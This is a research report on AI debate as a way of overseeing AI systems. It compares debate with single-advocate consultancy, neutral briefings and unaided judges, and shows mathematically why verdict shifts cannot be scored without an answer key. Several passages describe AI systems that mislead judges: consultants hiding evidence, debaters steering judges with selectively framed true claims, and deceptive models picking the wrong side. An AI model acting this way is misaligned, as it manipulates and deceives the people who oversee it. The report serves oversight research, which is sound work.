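# Comparing AI debate verdicts with consultancy, neutral briefings and unaided judgment

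## What is compared, and why is there no answer key?

AI debate is a method of supervising artificial intelligence in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a less informed judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which answer to accept. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for training systems whose work people cannot check directly. To find out whether the arguments help, researchers give the same questions to other judges who hear a single advocate, read a balanced summary or get no arguments at all. If researchers have an answer key, a trusted record of the right answers, they can count how often each group of judges is right. There is no such record for questions of value, policy and strategy, so researchers can only compare the judges' verdicts with one another.

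### Supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor

Researchers call the underlying problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines this as the ability to supervise AI models reliably, through labels, reward signals or critiques, even after the models reach broadly human-level performance. Developers often train models by having people rate their outputs, then making highly rated outputs more likely. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that raters who cannot tell true outputs from false ones will train a model merely to sound truthful. Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a long AI-written report on public policy, which readers cannot grade unless they understand the science behind it and what would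 follow from its advice.

Debate adds a second AI system to look for the flaws. In the 2018 version, both systems see the question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks the debater who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If the first debater can't answer this, Bali wins.

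Nobody in that exchange mentions beaches or the weather in August, because a debate follows only one line through an enormous tree of possible arguments. The hope is that a strong debater would have chosen a better line if one existed, so the line taken is evidence about the whole tree. Irving and colleagues draw an analogy with an algorithmic judge whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the question. Such a judge can handle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check, by inspecting proposed answers. If it instead judges a debate between perfect players, it can handle everything in PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is much larger. They offer this only as an analogy, since human judges are not algorithms and real debaters are not perfect.

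The proposal assumes that in a debate before a human judge "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, each debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues treat the assumption as an empirical claim that could be true in some settings and false in others, and one of their doubts concerned moral questions. They describe a game in which the debaters can see a picture of a cat or a dog and the judge cannot. The argument narrows to a single pixel, which the judge is then shown. They write that one can believe debate works in that game and still doubt that it would talk people out of mistaken moral sentiments. A dispute about fairness may not narrow to a fact that the judge can check.

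On a contested question, it is also less clear what counts as a lie. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, object that most experiments treat defending the answer marked wrong as lying, even though a liar has to believe the claim is false. A debater might defend either side of a contested question in good faith. An opponent can still expose a false premise or a bad inference, but it may be impossible to refute the conclusion itself.

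### Four ways of putting a question to a judge

One question a judge might face is whether the national government should introduce a carbon tax, a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide released by burning fuel. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses carbon taxes as its example of a policy question driven by values, as opposed to a factual one such as whether the climate is changing. The judge, in this case a citizen on an advisory panel, must give a verdict, yes or no, and a credence, the probability she assigns to "yes" being the better answer.

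In unaided judgment, the judge sees only the question and answers it from what she already believes about fuel prices, the climate and the competence of governments.

In consultancy she talks with one AI system that argues for one answer, say the tax. It explains that a price on carbon lets each firm find its own cheapest way of cutting emissions. She asks what happens to people in the countryside who have to drive. The consultant replies that the government could pay the revenue back to households. This is true, but the bill before parliament contains no such payment, and nobody is there to tell her. Michael and colleagues introduced this condition as a baseline for debate, using a coin toss to decide which answer the consultant defends. They meant it to represent a worst case of training on human ratings, in which a single expert who is better informed than the judge argues for the wrong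 answer half the time. They also doubled the consultant's length limit so that a round of consultancy could contain as much argument as a round of debate. Later researchers have added variants, including one in which the consultant picks its own side.

In debate, the system arguing against the tax can immediately raise the missing objection that the bill includes no payment to households. Its opponent then has to concede, show that a second bill provides one, or argue that the tax is worth having anyway. The debaters in the 2018 proposal chose their own answers and could choose the same one. Later experiments have mostly assigned them opposite sides, and "debate" here means that arrangement.

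A neutral briefing gives the judge the considerations on both sides from a writer who isn't arguing for either. It might be a page with the case for the tax, the case against it and a few words on the trade-off. Stray and colleagues had an AI model write texts of roughly this form. People can disagree about what makes a briefing neutral. Stray and colleagues consider only responses that can't be changed to please one camp more without pleasing the other less, and choose the one that the two camps approve of most equally. That is a sensible standard for a source that both camps are supposed to trust, but a briefing could satisfy everyone and still omit the fact about the bill that would have settled the matter for this judge.

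Debate, consultancy and unaided judgment are standard conditions in the field. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compare them in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses much the same set, with an unaided judge who sees only the problem and a proposed answer. Only the neutral briefing gives the judge both sides' arguments without a contest between advocates.

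### Why nobody can mark the verdicts

Oversight methods are usually tested by sandwiching, an idea that Bowman and colleagues take from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. In their description, researchers choose a task at which an AI model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants do the task with the model's help but without any from the experts, who then mark the results. A simpler version marks the results against existing labels instead of using experts, but both versions need a source of correct answers.

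The dependence is easy to see in the scoring rule that Michael and colleagues set for their judges. A judge's score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the credence that the judge ends up giving to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to prolong the session. The logarithm rewards honest credences, and the second term puts a small price on more argument. Their questions were about short stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not, so each had a correct answer on file. Now apply the rule to the panel member. She extends the debate twice and finishes 80% confident that the country should adopt the tax. If "yes" is correct she scores about −0.42, and if "no" is correct about −2.42. Nothing in the transcript, or in her credence, tells anyone which number to write down.

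Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, recognized that this difficulty is inherent in the project. They want to use debate where no other source of truth exists, because developers who had one would train their models on it directly. Without one, nobody can measure whether debate found the correct answer. They recommended starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and working up to value-laden ones, but most experiments still use questions with known answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) again restricts itself to topics with verifiable answers. It names only one earlier debate experiment that used subjective questions, by Carro and colleagues, who acknowledge that they could not compute their judges' accuracy. It is uncertain how far results from questions with known answers apply to value-laden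 ones. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of debate as a training method, cautions that the tasks that matter most for oversight, including value judgments, may behave differently.

In an interview, Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving suggested two partial substitutes for an answer key. The first is to use a question where experimenters are sure of one aspect of the answer. They may not know whether a candidate deserves the job, but they know that two identical résumés should not be treated differently because of the name at the top. The second is to find two experts who agree, toss a coin and make one of them argue for the opposite view. A version of the résumé test would work for the carbon tax, since the panel member's verdict on a bill should not depend on which party's name is printed on it. A debate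 that fails such a test has a fault, but it could pass and still lead her to the wrong verdict on the tax.

### Unknown, known too late, or disputed

The carbon tax question has several parts, and their answers are missing for different reasons. What would count as better oversight differs too.

Some parts concern facts that are true today but that nobody has established. For example, the poorest tenth of households in a country spend a certain share of their income on fuel, even if nobody has ever surveyed them. Better oversight here means verdicts closer to the truth, whether or not the judge feels better informed. Researchers can gather indirect evidence by testing the same method on similar questions about countries that have done the survey, but they then have to assume that judges and debaters behave the same way in both cases.

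Other parts concern the future. People may learn in ten years whether the tax cut emissions by a fifth in that time, but parliament votes this spring. Better oversight still means verdicts closer to the truth, and for verdicts given as probabilities, it means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Researchers could save the verdicts and score them once the results are known, but by then the AI systems that made the arguments will be long obsolete. If parliament rejects the tax, the question will still have an answer, but no one will learn it. Strategic decisions about AI pose the same problem with higher stakes. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses judgments about whether a new AI system is safe to deploy, where an overly optimistic assessment could put a dangerous system into use before anyone catches the mistake.

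The values part of the question is how much households should pay now to benefit people not yet born. Philosophers dispute whether such a question has a correct answer independent of what anyone thinks. Irving and Askell leave the dispute open and observe that, either way, developers can't use that kind of correctness as a training target. They aim instead at the answer a person would give with all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time to think and no distorting biases, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. By that standard, oversight improves when it brings the judge closer to what she would conclude if she were well informed. A fully informed judge would know the fuel figure, so the standard matches the truth there, but on values the two can differ. Someone who believes in moral facts will say that a well-informed judge with cruel values is still wrong.

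This standard has problems too. Irving and Askell expect people and cultures to disagree even at reflective equilibrium, so two panel members could reach opposite verdicts on the tax and both count as well served. They also quote an objection from the economist Robert Sugden, who denies that there is a perfectly rational person inside each of us, hidden by psychological error. If Sugden is right, the panel member may have no settled conclusion to uncover, and her verdict could depend on which considerations she met first. Nobody can consult the informed version of her, either. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael calls the distance between what people think they want and what they would ideally want the "idealization gap", and concedes that researchers have no idea how to bridge it.

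Her yes or no combines all of these parts. If it changes, the cause could be a better estimate of fuel spending, a different forecast or a new view of what people today owe future generations, and we can't tell which from the verdict alone.

### Information or persuasion

Suppose two panel members each begin with a credence of 40% in favor of the tax and leave the same debate at 70%. One had assumed that the treasury would keep the money, and learned that a second bill returns it to households. The other could not say afterwards what the bills contain, but had heard one debater vividly describe a flooded town. Most people would say that the debate helped the first member and only swayed the second. An answer key would at least let researchers check, over many questions, whether shifts like these tend toward the right answers. Without one, they cannot tell from a changed verdict alone whether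 the debate informed someone or just persuaded them.

Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters would become convincing by revealing subtle points rather than by "misleading salesmanship", with each debater punishing the other's tricks. That safeguard works best against false statements. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) analyze the freedom a debater still has to choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order, even if every claim is accurate and the verdict correct. In their model, the debater has an aim besides winning. Among the strategies that keep its chance of winning above some threshold, it picks the one that best serves that other aim. A debater for the carbon tax might win using only true statements about foreign competition, and leave the panel member with a new suspicion of foreign trade that she takes into her next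 decision. Holland and colleagues assume a task with a correct verdict, but a question of value has no such verdict to constrain the debaters.

Asking the judge whether she now understands the matter better does not settle whether she does. A listener asked Michael how anyone would know that a person's revised view of what they want is an improvement. He answered that the person should be able to look back and see how mistaken they had been, but he granted that someone could manipulate a person into thinking that.

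## What can a difference in verdicts show when nobody knows the answer?

Researchers who compare verdicts without an answer key can work out how much the judges' accuracy could have changed, but not whether it rose or fell. To tell the direction, they have to assume something about which answers are right. The derivations below are this report's own and cover questions with two possible answers, A and B, one of which is right.

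### The same shift can be a gain or a loss

Let *p* be the share of judges who choose answer A over answer B in one condition, say unaided judgment, and *p*′ the share who choose it in another, say debate. If A is right, accuracy changes by *p*′ − *p*. If B is right, accuracy goes from 1 − *p* to 1 − *p*′, which is the same change with the opposite sign. Suppose 40% of an advisory panel favor a carbon tax unaided and 60% favor it after a debate. The debate has made the panel 20 points more accurate if the tax is the right choice, and 20 points less accurate if it isn't.

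With *n* questions, write *s*₁ to *s*ₙ for the shifts toward A. The change in accuracy is the average of these shifts, after reversing the sign of each one where B is right. It therefore can't be larger than the average absolute shift, *S*, in either direction:

−*S* ≤ change in accuracy ≤ *S*, where *S* = (|*s*₁| + … + |*s*ₙ|)/*n*

If every shift in verdict went toward the right answer, accuracy rises by the full *S*. Reversing every answer in the answer key turns this gain into an equal loss. Any key can be reversed this way, so for every gain that fits the verdicts, an equal loss fits them just as well.

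Here are invented verdicts on four questions, with two keys that someone might propose.

| Question | "Yes" unaided | "Yes" after debate | Shift | First key | Second key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduce a carbon tax? | 40% | 60% | +20 | yes | no |
| Charge drivers to enter the city center? | 55% | 45% | −10 | no | yes |
| Build a nuclear power station? | 50% | 80% | +30 | yes | no |
| Ban short domestic flights? | 70% | 70% | 0 | yes | yes |

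The absolute shifts average 15 percentage points. Under the first answer key, debate raises accuracy from 51.25% to 66.25%. Under the second, it lowers accuracy from 58.75% to 43.75%. If "yes" is right on all four questions, debate raises accuracy by 10 points.

The flight ban makes no difference to the comparison, whatever the right answer is. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, uses the same fact to choose between trained classifiers, since an example on which all the candidates make the same prediction can't change their ranking by accuracy. So if debate and unaided judgment produced identical shares on every question, a researcher could conclude without an answer key that debate had made no difference to accuracy.

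It matters that both conditions are scored against the same answer key. *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) gives a more general result for a single condition, using AI agents that filter documents for a human assessor. It proves that the agents' outputs alone leave accuracy anywhere between two limits, and that neither more agents nor unlimited data will identify the true value. The same reasoning puts unaided accuracy on the four questions between 41.25% and 58.75%, and accuracy after debate between 33.75% and 66.25%. Subtracting one range from the other overstates how much debate could have changed accuracy. It allows a change of as much as 25 points, which would require the flight ban to be right for one group of judges and wrong for the other. Kuboyama shows that, for the same reason, comparing two classifiers by their separate ranges gives a valid but weaker test.

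Chance also inflates *S* considerably when there are few judges. If 20 people answer in each condition, opinion is evenly split and debate has no effect, chance alone will produce an average absolute shift of about 12.5 points. The bound still holds for the people who took part, but it is very weak evidence of how debate would affect anyone else.

The bound has another weakness on questions of value, where even well-informed people may disagree, as Irving and Askell expected. Suppose one panel member switches from "yes" to "no" and another from "no" to "yes". The share of "yes" answers stays the same, but both members may have moved closer to the view they would hold if well informed, or both may have moved further from it. Researchers who accept that different people can have different right answers need to count individual switches, so the same judges have to answer before and after the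 debate. If they use separate groups and half of each group says "yes", they can't tell whether debate might have changed nobody's answer or everybody's.

### How often judges follow a consultant

In assigned consultancy, a coin toss decides which answer the consultant defends, and that makes a little more visible. Let *a* be the judge's accuracy when the consultant argues for the right answer and *b* the judge's accuracy when it argues for the wrong one. Each case comes up half the time, so

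accuracy = (*a* + *b*)/2

The judge sides with the consultant with probability *a* when the consultant is right, and with probability 1 − *b* when it is wrong. Averaging the two gives

following rate = (1 + *a* − *b*)/2

The assigned-side effect is how much more often judges choose an answer when the consultant argues for it than when it argues against it. If A is right, judges choose A with probability *a* when the consultant defends it and *b* when the consultant attacks it. If B is right, those probabilities are 1 − *b* and 1 − *a*. The difference is the same either way:

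assigned-side effect = *a* − *b*

Researchers can compute the assigned-side effect and the following rate from a record of who argued for what and how the judges voted. The two measures carry the same information because each depends only on *a* − *b*. Accuracy depends on *a* + *b*, which researchers can't compute without an answer key.

Suppose one group of judges has *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.5, and another has *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.2. Both follow the consultant 70% of the time, and both have an assigned-side effect of 40 points. But the first group is right 70% of the time and the second only 40%, which is worse than guessing. The second group might share a popular misconception. A consultant who tells them the truth persuades only some of them, while one who defends the misconception is arguing for what they already believe.

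The following rate can fall without accuracy improving, even though a fall seems to show judges thinking for themselves. Suppose researchers warn the first group that consultants can mislead, and the judges become warier of everything they hear. If *a* then drops to 0.75 and *b* rises to 0.65, the following rate falls from 70% to 55%, but accuracy stays at 70%.

Psychologists have run into this problem in studies of training against misinformation. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, separate discrimination, the ability to tell true headlines from false ones, from response bias, a general tendency to call headlines true or false. They measure both from the hit rate, which is how often people accept true items, and the false-alarm rate, which is how often they accept false ones. In consultancy these rates correspond to *a* and 1 − *b*, and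 the following rate is their average. In the online game Bad News, players practice the tricks used to spread misinformation. Early evaluations found that players trusted fake headlines less afterwards. But a later meta-analysis by two of the same psychologists found that, in all but two of the cases they reanalyzed, the game had made players more skeptical of news in general without improving their discrimination. One exception was a study of 1,002 people in India, which used different headlines before and after the game without swapping the two sets between participants. Seabrooke and colleagues swapped the sets in a study of 150 Indian participants and found no significant change in discrimination or response bias.

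Judges who follow advice more often don't necessarily make better judgments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

The assigned-side effect does at least limit accuracy. If a judge would accept the carbon tax after hearing a consultant defend it and reject it after hearing a consultant attack it, one of those verdicts must be wrong. When the effect, *e*, is positive, accuracy must lie between *e*/2 and 1 − *e*/2, because *a* can't exceed 1 and *b* can't fall below 0. With an effect of 40 points, for example, accuracy must be between 20% and 80%.

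Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use contradictions in a similar way to find errors that pairs of AI models share. They ask each model about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If both models accept both claims, we know they share an error even without doing the arithmetic. In their tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone could certify that at least 11% were. Contradictions can't reveal cases in which a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent. Similarly, judges whom no consultant can sway have an assigned-side effect of zero, whether they are right every time or wrong every time.

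*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used COVID-19 questions with known answers, and its figures give roughly 84% for *a* and 37% for *b*. Accuracy was 60%, but the assigned-side effect alone was consistent with any accuracy from about 23% to 77%.

A measure that looks much like the assigned-side effect does need an answer key. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) measures how much better an AI system scores by arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. In its example, a judge gives a truthful system's answer a credence of 0.8 and a lying system's answer a credence of 0.6. These don't have to add up to 1, because they come from two separate conversations. The score is the difference between the logarithms of the two credences, about 0.29. If we use shares of verdicts instead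 of logarithms of credences, the difference becomes *a* − (1 − *b*), or *a* + *b* − 1. This equals twice the accuracy minus 1, so calculating it requires knowing which system told the truth.

### Assumptions that give a shift its direction

Econometricians call a quantity partially identified when the data confine it to a range that only further assumptions can narrow. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) cites the Law of Decreasing Credibility, named by Charles Manski, who developed much of the theory of partial identification. Under this law, a conclusion becomes less believable as the assumptions behind it get stronger. Researchers comparing verdicts face this trade-off if they want to conclude that debate helped.

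Let *c* be the fraction of all the movement in verdicts that went toward right answers. Then

change in accuracy = (2*c* − 1)*S*

In the table above, the verdicts moved by 60 points in total. If "yes" is the right answer to every question, 50 of those points were towards the right answer, so *c* is 5/6 and the formula gives the gain of 10 points. Accuracy rises whenever *c* is above one half, so a researcher who claims only that accuracy rose has to defend only the claim that *c* is above one half.

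Irving and colleagues hoped that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, in which case debates should move people toward the truth more often than away from it. The experiment exists to test that hope, so a researcher can't assume it is true in order to interpret a difference in verdicts as a gain in accuracy.

Estimating *c* from questions with known answers is less circular. If 65% of the movement on those questions went toward right answers, and the same fraction holds on the four policy questions, then an *S* of 15 points implies a gain of 4.5 points. But the fraction may not be the same, because judges who move toward the truth about a short story may not do so about a tax.

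If researchers can later obtain the answers to a few questions, perhaps by paying for a careful investigation, they should choose questions on which the verdicts differed. In 108 comparisons on nine datasets, Kuboyama found that labels for the examples on which classifiers disagreed were enough to settle every accuracy-based choice between them.

This shortcut doesn't work for every measure of success. A panel looking for a few dangerous proposals among many harmless ones might prefer F1, a score that ignores correct "no" verdicts and combines the share of real cases a judge finds with the share of its "yes" verdicts that are correct. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*, give an example with ten items and two classifiers. The classifiers agree on seven items, calling three positive and four negative. The first classifier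 calls the other three items positive and the second calls them negative. Only one of those three is really positive, so the second classifier gets one more item right and is more accurate. Yet even if we also know that four of the ten items are positive, either classifier can have the higher F1. If the other three positives are among the items that both called negative, the first classifier scores 1/5 and the second scores 0. If they are the items that both called positive, the second scores 6/7 and the first scores 4/5.

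Researchers can also change something that shouldn't affect the answer. *VoirDire* (2026), which deals with panels of AI judges, proves that the judges' outputs alone cannot show whether a shared tendency tracks quality or something irrelevant, such as length. It varies the length or formatting of a text while trying to keep its quality the same, and checks which scores move. For the carbon tax, researchers could rerun the debate with both sides' arguments cut to the same length. If half of the shift toward the tax disappears, the extra length probably caused that half. The panel may still have reached the right verdict, but that part of the shift is poor evidence that it did.

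### Scoring verdicts against an imperfect reference

Researchers often turn to a reference verdict instead, from a group of experts, a citizens' assembly that has deliberated for weeks or a stronger AI model. Suppose the reference is right with probability *r*, and debate increases the judges' agreement with it by *d* points. A move toward the reference raises accuracy when the reference is right and lowers it when the reference is wrong. If the reference is right equally often where judges move, the expected change in accuracy is

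*rd* − (1 − *r*)*d* = (2*r* − 1)*d*

With *r* = 0.7 and *d* = 10, judges gain 7 points from moves toward right answers and lose 3 from moves toward wrong ones, so accuracy rises by 4 points. If the reference is right only half the time, accuracy does not rise, however closely judges come to agree with it.

This formula depends mostly on the condition about where judges move. Under that condition, judges shift toward the reference as much, on average, when it is wrong as when it is right, as would happen if something in the debate drew them to the reference's answer regardless of its merits. It is at least as natural to assume that debate draws judges toward the truth and that the reference's mistakes are unrelated to how judges move. Judges would then move away from the reference wherever it is wrong, and the rise in agreement would understate their gain in accuracy.

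The second assumption underlies the usual way of correcting for an unreliable AI grader. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, starts from an equation for the share of answers that such a grader marks as correct. If the grader is equally reliable on right and wrong answers, the equation becomes

observed agreement = (2*r* − 1) × accuracy + (1 − *r*)

To recover the gain in accuracy, we now have to divide the rise in agreement by 2*r* − 1 instead of multiplying by it. The same 10-point rise in agreement with the same 70% reliable reference means a 25-point gain in accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that this kind of correction is exact when researchers know how often the grader recognizes right answers and how often it recognizes wrong ones, but they would need trusted answers to learn either figure.

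Errors in the reference are worse when the judges come to share them, because they can turn the gain into a loss. The AI model that supplies the reference may have learned from much the same text as the debaters and picked up the same misconception about who pays fuel taxes. The debaters then argue fluently for that misconception, and the judges' verdicts shift most on the questions where the reference is wrong. The table compares the three cases, all with a reference that is right 70% of the time.

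| What draws the judges | Shift toward the reference where it is right | Shift toward the reference where it is wrong | Average shift toward the reference | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reference's answer, right or wrong | +10 | +10 | +10 | +4 |
| The truth | +25 | −25 | +10 | +25 |
| Mostly the reference's mistakes | +4 | +24 | +10 | −4.4 |

Without an answer key, a researcher sees only the average shift, which is the same in every row. Knowing that the reference is right 70% of the time doesn't help the researcher choose between the rows.

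AI models often share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, on judging which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Reference answers from one of these models would be highly accurate overall but still a poor check on a debate between the other two.

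An error in the reference does less damage to a comparison if both conditions share it equally. Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, studied this problem in medicine, where doctors compare two tests for a disease using a third, unreliable test. They warn that an imperfect reference can bias the comparison between the two tests as well as each test's accuracy figure. When researchers score AI debate and unaided judgment against an AI reference, the two conditions are unlikely to share its errors equally, because debaters can pass the reference's mistakes on to their judges, while unaided judges don't hear the debate.

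The reference can also be more reliable for some of the things it scores than for others. Fiedler had an AI grader mark two models' answers to biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The grader was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. Correcting for the grader's errors as if it were equally reliable for both models could then lead to the apparently confident but false conclusion that the better model was worse.

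Human experts are an imperfect reference because they make mistakes and often disagree. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, cites disagreement between expert labelers on up to 25% of cases in some medical research and about 30% in studies of satellite images. A classifier usually looks less accurate than it is when the reference's errors are independent of its own, but it looks more accurate than it is when the errors are strongly correlated. Experts' errors may be correlated with those an AI debate produces. If the debaters in a carbon tax debate rely on papers by economists, they could spread the economists' mistakes to the panel, and each mistake would count as an improvement when the panel's verdicts are scored against the economists'.

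## What does the gap between debate and a single advocate measure?

In several experiments, judges were right more often after a debate than after assigned consultancy, where a single advocate argues for a side chosen by coin toss. Most of that advantage seems to come from hearing a case for each answer. Rebuttal has added little where researchers have tried to isolate its effect. The size of the advantage also depends on how often the single advocate defends a wrong answer, which nobody can count when the question is about values.

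### Human debaters and hidden stories

The stories that Michael and colleagues hid from their judges were science fiction and averaged about 28,000 characters. The team kept only questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the text and that everyone got right with unlimited time. Each question had two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. General knowledge was almost no help to judges, and in 91% of debates the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

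Nineteen people served as debaters and judges, twelve of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team. In each round a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations that the software marked as genuine. Both limits were twice as high for a consultant. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop.

The judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average and consultancies 4.0. Under the scoring rule, a judge who stopped immediately and reported 50% would score −1. Judges of debates averaged −0.89 and judges of consultancies −1.24, so on average judges of consultancies did worse than if they had stopped immediately, even though consultants quoted more of the story per round than two debaters did together. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges have little reason to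 believe a lone consultant's unsupported claims, whereas a debater's claim becomes more credible when the opponent can't refute it.

With samples this small, the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points. The team also didn't assign sessions to the conditions entirely at random. They began collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't develop consultancy until June, and the mix of participants changed over those months. They ran partial checks for this.

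When GPT-4 did the arguing, the gap disappeared. Human judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story as the human debaters and often repeated quotations it had already used. It was also bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when the AI consultant argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one, so the assigned-side effect was about −13 points. Michael and colleagues think judges may have been able to tell from a badly executed lie which side the coin toss had given the consultant.

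The team looked for the causes of the roughly two dozen wrong verdicts each in debate and consultancy with human experts. In 52% of the consultancy mistakes, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. In 46% of the debate mistakes, the debater with the right answer had failed to use important evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round. Michael and colleagues expect more skilled debaters to make fewer of these omissions and more skilled consultants to hide evidence better, so the gap should widen as AI improves. Replacing GPT-4 with human experts did raise accuracy in debate and lower it in consultancy, but neither change was statistically significant. They also acknowledge that a more skilled debater on the wrong side will find better tricks.

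### The gap arises when the consultant is wrong

Michael and colleagues designed assigned consultancy as a worst case. An AI trained on human ratings might mislead people only occasionally, for example by agreeing with whatever they seem to believe. Assigning the consultant's answer by coin toss makes the problem frequent enough to study. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in this kind of consultancy. Usually, though, that model has picked its own answer and is right more than half the time.

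This difference matters a great deal to the result. Human consultants defending the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time, so the judges' accuracy with them, *b*, was 60%. Overall accuracy was 74%, which means that accuracy with consultants defending the right answer, *a*, was about 88% if the coin toss split the sessions evenly. Accuracy in debate was 84%, so

gap = ½(84 − 88) + ½(84 − 60) = −2 + 12 = 10 points

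Debate was 24 points better than a consultant on the wrong side. It was about 4 points worse than a consultant on the right side, though a difference that small could be chance.

If the consultant is right with probability *q* instead of one half, and judges respond to it as they did in the experiment, their accuracy is 60 + 28*q* percent, which reaches debate's 84% when *q* is about 86%. Judges who knew that the consultant was usually right would trust it more and could reach 84% accuracy at a lower *q*. A judge who accepted everything it said would do so when *q* is 84%. The ten-point gap is therefore partly a result of choosing the consultant's side by coin toss, and a comparison with a more reliable consultant could have shown no gap or favored consultancy.

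### Letting the consultant choose its side

In *Open consultancy*, Fabien Roger (2024) objected that this makes assigned consultancy too easy to beat. He compared it to a one-round debate with one side removed at random. He proposed open consultancy instead, where the AI picks the answer it will defend.

In Roger's version, developers train the AI to make the judge as confident as possible in the answer the AI chose. They use the judge's ratings only for training and accept the AI's choice on new questions as final. If true answers are easier to defend convincingly, even an AI that would prefer to mislead people gets higher ratings by arguing for the truth.

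One of his toy models shows how this could outperform debate. Suppose that the convincingness of the case for the right answer varies from question to question around an average of ε, and that of the case for the wrong answer around −ε, both following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The truth has a small advantage, and σ, the noise in what judges find convincing, is much larger. A debate gives the right answer only when the case for it happens to be the more convincing of the two. The probability of that is

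Φ(√2 · ε/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is a tenth of σ, debate is right about 56% of the time. But an AI that can't predict the noise will always do better on average by choosing the right answer, so open consultancy is right every time. Training averages out the judge's noise, while every debate is exposed to it.

This result holds only if the noise in the two cases is independent, the AI cannot predict that noise, and neither case becomes more or less convincing when the judge reads them side by side. Roger called these assumptions "somewhat unrealistic".

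Roger saw another advantage of open consultancy on questions that take a long calculation. An open consultant can do the calculation and defend whatever answer it reaches, whereas a consultant with an assigned answer has little use for honest work that may support the other side. He gave a 70% probability that open consultancy, with the training he described, would beat both assigned consultancy and debate on questions about short stories like those Michael and colleagues used.

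A commenter who had worked on the debate experiments defended the coin toss. If researchers already know that a model is right 90% of the time, the commenter argued, a judge can be right 90% of the time by accepting all its answers, without supervising it. Comparing that result with a debate that starts from even odds would confuse the model's accuracy with what the supervision added. The more the judge knows at the start, the harder it is to see any difference between methods. The commenter never meant assigned consultancy as a practical way to answer questions. For practical use, the commenter thought it fair to compare open consultancy with open debate, where the model picks the answer it rates most likely to win and defends it against the next most likely one.

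Roger accepted that debate could share the benefits of letting the AI choose. He also agreed that assigned consultancy is a useful "debugging baseline" for researchers trying to make debate work. But he thought researchers who want to know how best to use an expert they don't trust should compare debate with the strongest alternative.

Another commenter disputed the idea that an argument is equally convincing under every method. Someone could write a plausible argument that √3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A non-expert might accept either one alone, but a judge who reads both has to choose. In a debate, the judge's credences in the two answers must add up to 100%. In two separate consultancies, one judge could end up 90% confident in one answer and the other judge 90% confident in the opposite answer. If false cases are sometimes more convincing when read alone, a deceptive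 AI can choose the wrong side on every such question, whereas an AI assigned its side by coin toss would argue the wrong side only half the time.

Roger conceded that interaction between arguments often matters and that open consultancy would probably work less well than debate for very capable AIs. He thought it was an empirical question when this begins to matter and on which tasks.

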